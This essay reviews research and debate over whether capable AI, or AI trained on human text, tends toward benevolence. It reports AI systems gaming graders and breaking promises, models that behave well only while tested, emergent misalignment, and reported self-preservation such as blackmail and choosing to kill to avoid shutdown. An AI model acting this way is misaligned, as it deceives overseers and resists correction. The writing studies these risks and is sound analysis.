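Some of the values were bad. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. These results show that a capable model can have fairly consistent preferences that few people would call benevolent. They aren't evidence that smarter models are worse, because the paper doesn't show that such biases grow with capability.

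### Closer to people or further away?

Two other studies compare models' moral judgements with those of humans and seem to reach opposite conclusions. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) finds that larger models agree with people more, while *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) finds that more capable models agree less.

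Takemoto used the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from 233 countries and territories made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The dilemmas vary nine factors, such as whether the potential victims are young or old, human or animal, and crossing legally or illegally. Takemoto put thousands of these dilemmas to 75 versions of language models and measured how much each factor affected each model's choices. This gave nine numbers per model, and he calculated their overall distance, D, from the corresponding human numbers. If S is the size of a model, the trend was

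D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large is therefore about 21% closer to the human average, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Size accounted for about half of the variation in this distance across models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to the human average, especially if they were small.

Kirgis gave 21 models 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour and asked how wrong each was, from 0 to 4. He compared their answers with those of a representative sample of Americans. The cases come from moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For example, a boy who laughs at an amputee violates care, and an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year violates loyalty. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models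 were further from the American average. They gave more weight to care, fairness and liberty, and less to loyalty and authority.

Both findings can be true, because the studies cover different moral questions, and hardly anything in the Moral Machine tests loyalty or sanctity. A larger model might move closer to most people by more reliably sparing five people instead of one, or a child instead of a dog, but move further from them by seeing less and less harm in the employee's jokes. The human comparison groups also differ: one is made up of volunteers from around the world, the other only of Americans. Kirgis's trend is the less certain of the two, because he has fewer models and reads the trend from a two-dimensional map of their answers instead of fitting it to a measure of capability.

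Neither study measures benevolence. The Moral Machine's nine factors include social status and physical fitness. If people on average prefer to save the rich and the fit, a model gets a better score by learning to prefer them too. Someone who judged cruelty more harshly than most Americans do, and disobedience less harshly, would be further from the average but might well be kinder. Both studies also concern judgements about imaginary cases, not conduct.

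### What people assume about intelligent machines

The tendency claim appeals to people who have seen none of this evidence. Myers and Everett tested how strongly people believe it in nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants. In some of the studies, participants read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI, and rated the character before and after learning that a scientific breakthrough had made it far more intelligent.

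In the most relevant studies, participants were told to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals were, which is close to Bostrom's definition. They rated moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, separately from moral motivation, such as wanting to help others. They expected the breakthrough to increase both. The effect on motivation was about one standard deviation for the machine, roughly twice as large as for Tom.

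In the last study, participants expected greater intelligence to make both Tom and OmegaAI more trustworthy but also more dangerous. These expectations are consistent, because a smarter machine that is probably kind could still do far more damage than a less intelligent one if it turned out to be unkind.

Myers and Everett accept, citing Takemoto's work, that more capable AI systems currently tend to agree more with human moral judgements. But they attribute this largely to safety training, and say that a capable model without such training doesn't show the same agreement. On this view, people who trust a model because it is intelligent may be right to trust it, but for the wrong reason, and their trust would be misplaced as soon as a company cut back on safety work.

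This explanation is plausible, but their experiments were on people, so they don't test it. Takemoto's data can't settle it either. After he controlled for model size, newer models were no closer to human judgements than older ones, which is a little surprising if better safety training was responsible. But 95% of his models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to show, and he mostly chose models that had already been trained as assistants. Large models may learn human judgements from the text they first train on, from later training, or from both.

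### What would block the tendency claim

Arguing against the tendency claim requires evidence about how training selects goals, as a version of the toy population shows. Suppose developers create 2,000 candidate superintelligences, half of them benevolent, and keep only those that behave well in tests. If 95% of the benevolent machines pass and only 5% of the others do, the developers keep 1,000 machines, 950 of them benevolent.

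Now suppose that the other machines can tell when someone is testing them, and behave well until the test is over. If 95% of them pass too, the developers keep 950 machines of each kind, and only half of the survivors are benevolent. In general,

odds after testing = odds before testing × (pass rate of benevolent machines ÷ pass rate of the others)

Greater intelligence could change these numbers in either direction. It might help benevolent machines understand what people want and so pass more often. It might also help non-benevolent machines recognise tests and work out what the testers hope to see. If the second effect were larger, the tests would become less useful as machines became more intelligent, and the proportion of benevolent machines could fall.

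The size of the space of possible minds doesn't appear in the formula. It would matter if developers drew their candidates from that space at random, because hardly any would then be benevolent. If only one candidate in a million were benevolent, and the tests were 19 times as likely to pass a benevolent machine as any other, only about one in 53,000 of the machines that passed would be benevolent. But as Goertzel says, nobody builds machines that way. The starting odds depend on what training produces, and researchers have to study trained machines to find that out.

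A useful experiment would train models of increasing capability by the same method, with no training aimed at their values, and observe what they do when they have good reason to think nobody will check. If the more capable models behaved better, that would support the claim that smarter minds tend to be kinder, and safety training couldn't explain the result. If they behaved no better, or behaved better only when they expected someone to check, greater intelligence would not be a reason to expect kindness, even if every model on the market were kind.

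## The claim that minds trained on human data inherit human values

Developers first train today's most capable AI systems on an enormous amount of human writing. According to the human-data claim, a system trained this way acquires broadly human values along with human knowledge. If so, a superintelligence developed from such a system would start with some concern for others, because most people have some.

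The orthogonality thesis doesn't refute this claim, because the claim is only about machines that learn from people. To refute it, a critic needs evidence about what training on human data produces.

Even if the claim is true, it may not be reassuring. People want status and revenge as well as the good of others, so a machine that inherits human values could turn out like a cruel person. Anyone who expects a benevolent machine also has to assume that it will inherit the kinder values and that later training will leave them in place.

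### A copied brain and a trained network

Bostrom thought it a mistake to expect an AI to have human motives. He argued that even an alien would probably care about food, injury and its offspring because it had evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. He made an exception for a digital copy of a human brain.

A language model is somewhere between these cases. It didn't evolve, but it learns from text written by people, who did. It is still much less like a person than a copied brain would be. A faithful copy of a mother's brain would include whatever makes her care about her children, whereas a language model learns only from what she and others have written about their children. Training adjusts the model until it predicts such text well, and it might do so without anything in it that works like caring.

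A copied brain would also have one person's values. A language model learns to predict text by millions of writers who disagree with each other, so it isn't obvious whose values it would inherit.

Bostrom worried that copying a brain, or enhancing the copy later, would corrupt its values. Similar problems could arise in a language model, which might learn the wrong values from human text, or learn the right ones and lose them when developers train it further.

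### Learning values along with facts

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues for the human-data claim in detail in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He counts any systematic preference as a value, and begins by explaining why nobody could write them all down. Someone buying a household product may care about its price, safety, beauty, reliability and effect on the environment. Even with a list of 24 such criteria, no one could say exactly how well a product scores on each or how much each should count. People also rely on many values without noticing them, as King Midas did when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot that he also wanted to eat.

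Language models avoid this problem because nobody has to list the values for them. A model continues a text with probable words, and it learns what is probable from human texts, whose writers mostly say things their readers will accept as true and decent. Asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", a model will very probably write something like "morally wrong" and almost certainly not "a type of motor sport". It does this without checking possible endings against a separate set of moral rules. Training on human ratings then makes acceptable answers even more likely.

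Heylighen applies this to the paperclip maximiser. Suppose someone asks a very capable language model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, and the model knows a way to turn living tissue into paperclips. He puts the probability that it would suggest using people at zero, because the model chooses each step for its plausibility in context, not only because it would produce more paperclips, and nothing in its training would make this step plausible. He allows a possible exception if the model has read discussions of Bostrom's thought experiment.

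He also thinks language models have no drive to survive or dominate. Animals have to survive and compete for resources, so natural selection made them selfish. Developers select AI systems for usefulness, and users supply the goals. But if models absorb values from human writing, it is hard to see why they would absorb only the unselfish ones. People often write about ambition and the fear of death, and a model could learn to act on such motives without having evolved them.

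Heylighen still thinks AI could be dangerous. A criminal could ask a model for help, or a model might try to save a user's job by blackmailing the user's boss. He worries most about AI agents that can copy themselves. If the copies varied, those best at spreading would multiply, much as computer viruses do, and might compete with people for electricity. He therefore accepts that AI could acquire dangerous values if it no longer depended on being useful to people.

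### The frame problem

So far, this argument is only about language models, and Bostrom could accept all of it. But Heylighen also argues that separating knowledge from values would expose any possible mind to the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what matters in a world with far too many possibilities to examine. This claim conflicts with the orthogonality thesis.

He illustrates the problem with chess. If a player has about 30 moves to choose from at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The number is even larger for writing, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, answers of 500 words. No computer could ever examine them all and choose the best.

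A mind therefore has to ignore nearly everything, and Heylighen thinks its values determine what it ignores. A thirsty animal notices water and pays little attention to most of the landscape. If an agent first built a neutral model of the world and then scored every possible plan by how many paperclips it would produce, it would never act. If it decided to remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds as well as people. It would also have to consider how its solutions affected each other, since replacing wood with metal to stop termites makes rust more likely. Heylighen concludes that a machine obsessed with one goal is astronomically unlikely to exterminate humanity.

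The frame problem is a good reason to think that a mind needs some way to tell what is relevant, but not that it must care about anyone. Chess programs can't examine 10⁸⁸ sequences either, yet they easily beat the best human players by examining only some continuations and estimating which positions are good for their side. These estimates are values in Heylighen's broad sense, but they concern only winning at chess. A paperclip maximiser could learn from experience that the price of steel matters to its plans and the colour of the factory doesn't.

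A machine could also learn from people what is relevant without sharing their aims. For example, a poacher and a gamekeeper look for the same tracks, and a machine that had read what both wrote would know which tracks to look for when helping either of them.

A machine can also be dangerous without finding the best possible plan. Human conquerors took a great deal of territory without listing every obstacle in their way.

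Heylighen also replies that flexible minds need many values that hold each other in check. People restrain themselves in one situation and indulge themselves in another, and he thinks this inconsistency helps them adapt. If he is right, a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips might be less capable than one with many goals. This would count against Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, on which a mind can pursue any tractable goal without being inefficient. But a mind can have many competing values without being benevolent, just as a warlord may have to balance his desires for wealth, glory and loyal sons while wanting nothing good for his enemies.

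### What else people write

The narrower claim about language models depends on what human writing contains, not on the frame problem. Heylighen thinks the texts models learn from are highly unlikely to include criminal plans to murder or steal. But people have written a great many crime novels, as well as war propaganda, confessions and racist pamphlets.

The probability of a cruel sentence depends on the text before it. "Killing innocent people is" will usually be followed by condemnation, but after ten pages of a fictional murderer's diary, the most plausible next sentence may describe how much he enjoys killing. A model that couldn't continue the diary would be worse at predicting human text, so the first stage of training encourages the ability to write as cruel people do. The model learns to write as many different characters, and the prompt and later training affect which one it writes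 as.

Defenders can reply that humane values are still especially easy to learn. *IABIED Book Review*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects several reasons for this. Values appear throughout books and conversations. Nearly everyone in a society understands them, so they can't be extremely complicated. They may also be a "natural abstraction", a concept such as "tree" or "fairness" that different learners tend to arrive at because it summarises a lot of detail. On this view, which its supporters call "alignment by default", a model would come to represent human values as it learns about the world.

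Training on human data is a good reason to think that a capable model will understand human values, and perhaps that developers can easily train it to follow them. It doesn't show that the model will be committed to those values. Anyone who understands fairness well also understands unfairness, and a model needs both concepts to predict what people write.

### Wrong answers and wicked characters

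Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a small amount of unrelated training can make a well-behaved model behave badly in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned language models, which means they trained finished models a little more, on a small set of examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with code that contained security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then gave toxic replies to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

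In the experiment, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the request presented it as educational. So learning to write flawed code isn't enough to make a model toxic. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever supplies it. Someone who slips a security flaw into a stranger's program is probably malicious, but a teacher may have a good reason to show one to students.

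In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) measured how harmful such models become and whether more training can undo the damage. They trained copies of three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. They then retrained each copy on the same kind of material with correct answers or secure code.

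The researchers tested the models with 320 prompts meant to provoke insults, stereotypes or harmful advice. Each model answered every prompt ten times. Another copy of GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and only the most harmful of the ten counted. The table gives the average scores for the three sizes, on a scale from 0 (completely harmless) to 1 (overtly harmful).

| Training material | Original models | After bad examples | After retraining |
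|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Code | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

These scores measure the models near their worst, so 0.71 doesn't mean that 71% of a model's answers were harmful. But the change is very large for training data with no mention of insults or stereotypes.

Retraining reversed about 44% of the increase for trivia and 47% for code. The results varied a lot with model size. The largest trivia model fell from 0.80 to 0.18, which is close to normal, while the smallest code model became slightly more harmful, rising from 0.21 to 0.23.

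The retraining gives the defenders some support. It consisted of correct trivia answers and secure code, with no moral instruction, yet it made most of the models behave better. This suggests that the better character was still available and that a little training could bring it back. Vaugrante and colleagues mention a hypothesis that emergent misalignment comes from an "evil persona" in the model, which would mean the models were behaving like a recognisable sort of bad person.

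But if 800 wrong answers can bring out that person, the good character isn't very secure. The original models had also been through their developers' safety training, so we can't tell how much of their good behaviour came from human text.

The results also undermine the idea that knowledge and values are inseparable in a language model. Vaugrante and colleagues asked the models to rate themselves, for example as harmless or harmful, without showing them any of their own answers. The models with bad trivia training rated their harmfulness at 0.62 on average, while the original models' ratings were near zero. The altered models could still tell harmful conduct from harmless conduct well enough to describe their own, so they had kept much of their moral knowledge even though they behaved badly.

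After retraining, the trivia models' stated intentions improved more than their conduct. Their score for choosing harmful over harmless actions in hypothetical situations fell from 0.92 to 0.09, but the harmfulness of their answers fell only to 0.43. Someone who judged the retrained models by their stated intentions would have thought them much safer than they were.

### Training a model to please its grader

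Developers rarely train models on insecure code deliberately, but they do use a great deal of reinforcement learning, and Dung argued that they can use almost any reward for it. Even when the reward looks sensible, a model might learn to aim for approval from the person or program grading its work, rather than for the good of the people the grader is supposed to represent.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 for reward-seeking, which they define as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They studied versions of o3 saved at four points during reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

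A model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is a high score will behave alike as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues gave models false beliefs that the grader's preferences conflicted with someone else's. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If each copy then used the style its documents attributed to the grader, both were following the grader.

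They measured the difference with the formula

Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂)

Here R₁ is how often the model uses a style when the grader likes it and the rival authority doesn't, and R₂ is how often it uses the same style when their preferences are swapped. The logit of a rate R is the logarithm of its odds, R ÷ (1 − R). A positive Δ means the model favors the grader's preferences over the rival authority's.

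Averaged over 14 coding tests, Δ rose during training whenever one of the two authorities was the grader, whether the other was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. It changed comparatively little when neither was the grader. So the later versions had become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to whatever documents they had read, though the trend was much clearer on some tests than on others.

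In another experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a programming task that it could complete only by using the tool. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often the models broke their promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
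|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late in training** | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify official reports, gave a similar pattern.

Before reading any of the documents, the early version of o3 broke its promise more often than it did afterwards, and the late version broke it at a rate close to 87%, so these figures don't show that o3 began honest and became dishonest. The influence of the model's beliefs about the grader did grow between the two versions. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late version knew what its developers wanted, recalling that the leadership treated a broken commitment as a failure, but it reasoned that the grader would want the tests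 to pass and broke its promise.

The effect may not be general. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. It isn't yet clear which differences between the two models or their training explain the different results.

One possible explanation is the variety of the training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test explanations like this one.

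Suppose an AI practises 10,000 tasks. If every task involves sorting lists, a good sorting habit can help with all of them, and the AI gains little by thinking about the grader. If there are instead 100 kinds of task, with 100 tasks of each, a habit suited to one kind can help only 100 times, while working out what the grader rewards can help with all 10,000. In this toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that the training is varied enough.

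But wanting to do what the developers intend would also help with every kind of task. If the grader always rewarded what they intended, training would not favour either motive. When the grader makes mistakes, a model that cares about the developers' intentions will sometimes lose points by doing what they wanted, while a reward-seeker will exploit the mistakes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, which language models often learned to exploit without anyone telling them to.

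Højmark and colleagues also tested the open model gpt-oss-120b and a copy that had learned to cheat during training. On average, beliefs about the grader shifted the original's choice of coding style by 33 percentage points and the cheating copy's by 86. Learning to exploit graders seems to make a model's choices depend more on what it believes graders prefer, even when there is nothing to exploit.

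The same study gives a reason to be less reassured by natural abstractions. Any capable model may learn the concept of human values, but Højmark and colleagues say it may also learn the concept of the grader, because the grader assigns its reward. If a model is easier to train towards a concept it already has, then reward-seeking becomes easier to train as well as kindness.

What a model learns from human text may still affect which motives it ends up with. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces, so a motive that is common at the start has an advantage. The research group Geodesic explores these "rich-get-richer dynamics" in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*. If pretraining made sincere helpfulness much more common than reward-seeking, helpfulness might remain more common. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also says it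 is far from certain that motives like reward-seeking will arise. Developers can use inoculation prompting, in which they tell a model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. A model whose motive is to follow instructions can then score well without acting against its developers' wishes.

### Alien goals or human failings

Yudkowsky and Soares think that training an AI on human text gives very little protection. In their view, an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". They say developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. An algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what preferences it has.

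They compare this process to evolution, which selected people for having descendants. People ended up wanting things that once went along with it, such as sweet food, and then invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* imagines a chatbot called Mink whose makers train it to delight its users. *IABIED Book Review* explains that Mink acquires some goal that delighted users happen to satisfy during training. Once Mink has more power, it finds that strings of nonsense satisfy the goal better, just as sucralose can satisfy a taste for sugar.

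The review also describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game, always putting the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely collected it. Reaching the end and collecting the coin had earned the same reward during training, and the AI had learned the wrong goal. Similarly, training could fail to distinguish an AI that cares about people from one that only writes what a caring person would write.

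Another of Yudkowsky and Soares's stories is less effective against the human-data claim. It describes intelligent alien birds that think it right to keep a prime number of stones in their nests, to show that human values are equally arbitrary products of evolution. But a network trained on everything the birds had written would learn about prime numbers too. The arbitrariness of human values is a weaker reason not to expect them in a mind that has read what people wrote than in one that has never encountered people.

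Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison with evolution. All three run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer. Evolution can change only genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly, as learning does in a brain. They therefore think a child is a better comparison. Someone raised in a culture where everyone considers it wrong to lend money at interest will very probably consider it wrong too.

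This is a fair criticism of the analogy, but direct control over a network doesn't determine which of two equally successful goals training produces. The AI that ran past the coin and o3 were both trained by adjusting their connections. A child raised among people who condemn moneylending has a human brain to begin with, which may be part of why the lesson takes hold.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, makes the milder objection that AI developers can pause training, test the results and make changes, while evolution had no engineer to do so. Companies also need to make useful products and obey the law. These are good reasons to expect developers to catch many bad goals, though tests are less useful against a model that tries to give its testers what they want.

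Barnett and colleagues also dispute the evidence for alien goals. Yudkowsky and Soares list several cases of AI systems behaving badly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, xAI's Grok was antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is "distinctly human, not alien", since people also blackmail, flatter and kill to survive, and Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare in AI systems, as it is in people.

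They may well be right about where the behaviour comes from, and emergent misalignment fits their view. If they are, the cases support the claim that AI inherits human values but weaken the hope that it will be benevolent. The self-preservation scenario also casts doubt on Heylighen's claim that language models have no motive to survive, although a model's choices in a hypothetical scenario are limited evidence of what it would do in a real one.

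The word "human" can also be applied too broadly, since almost anything an intelligent agent does will resemble something that some person has done. For example, one could call o3's reward-seeking human because students study for the test and employees flatter their bosses. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation could refute, but their own "human drives" theory has the same problem unless they say which behaviour would count as alien. A better test is whether a behaviour becomes more common during training on human text or during reinforcement learning. By that test, o3's growing focus on its grader looks more like a product of reinforcement learning, even if the idea of pleasing an examiner came from human writing.

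The two sides also disagree about how strongly good behaviour indicates good goals. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a friendly chatbot is weak evidence of friendly goals, because its developers trained it until it acted that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be equally suspicious of a colleague who brings in home-made cookies, since she might be planning to poison everyone. We trust the colleague partly because we know a lot about people, including how rarely they poison each other. We know much less about what motives reinforcement learning produces, and in the experiments on o3, apparent honesty could depend heavily on what the model thought its grader wanted.

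Barnett and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that developers can correct faults as they appear. They point out that models have become much easier to control over successive versions because developers released them, noticed problems and fixed them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this will stop working once a machine is powerful enough to resist correction, and that after that, developers' methods must work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sudden change. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. While AI systems are at that stage, people could still find and fix problems.

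Even a long intermediate period helps only if people can tell whether a repair has worked. The retrained trivia models professed good intentions while still giving many harmful answers, but Vaugrante and colleagues could detect this because the models did not hide it. Højmark and colleagues warn that reward-seeking may be harder to remove. If developers penalise a reward-seeking model for breaking a promise, it may learn only that this grader checks promises. It would then keep its promises in later tests and get the same scores as a model that had become honest.
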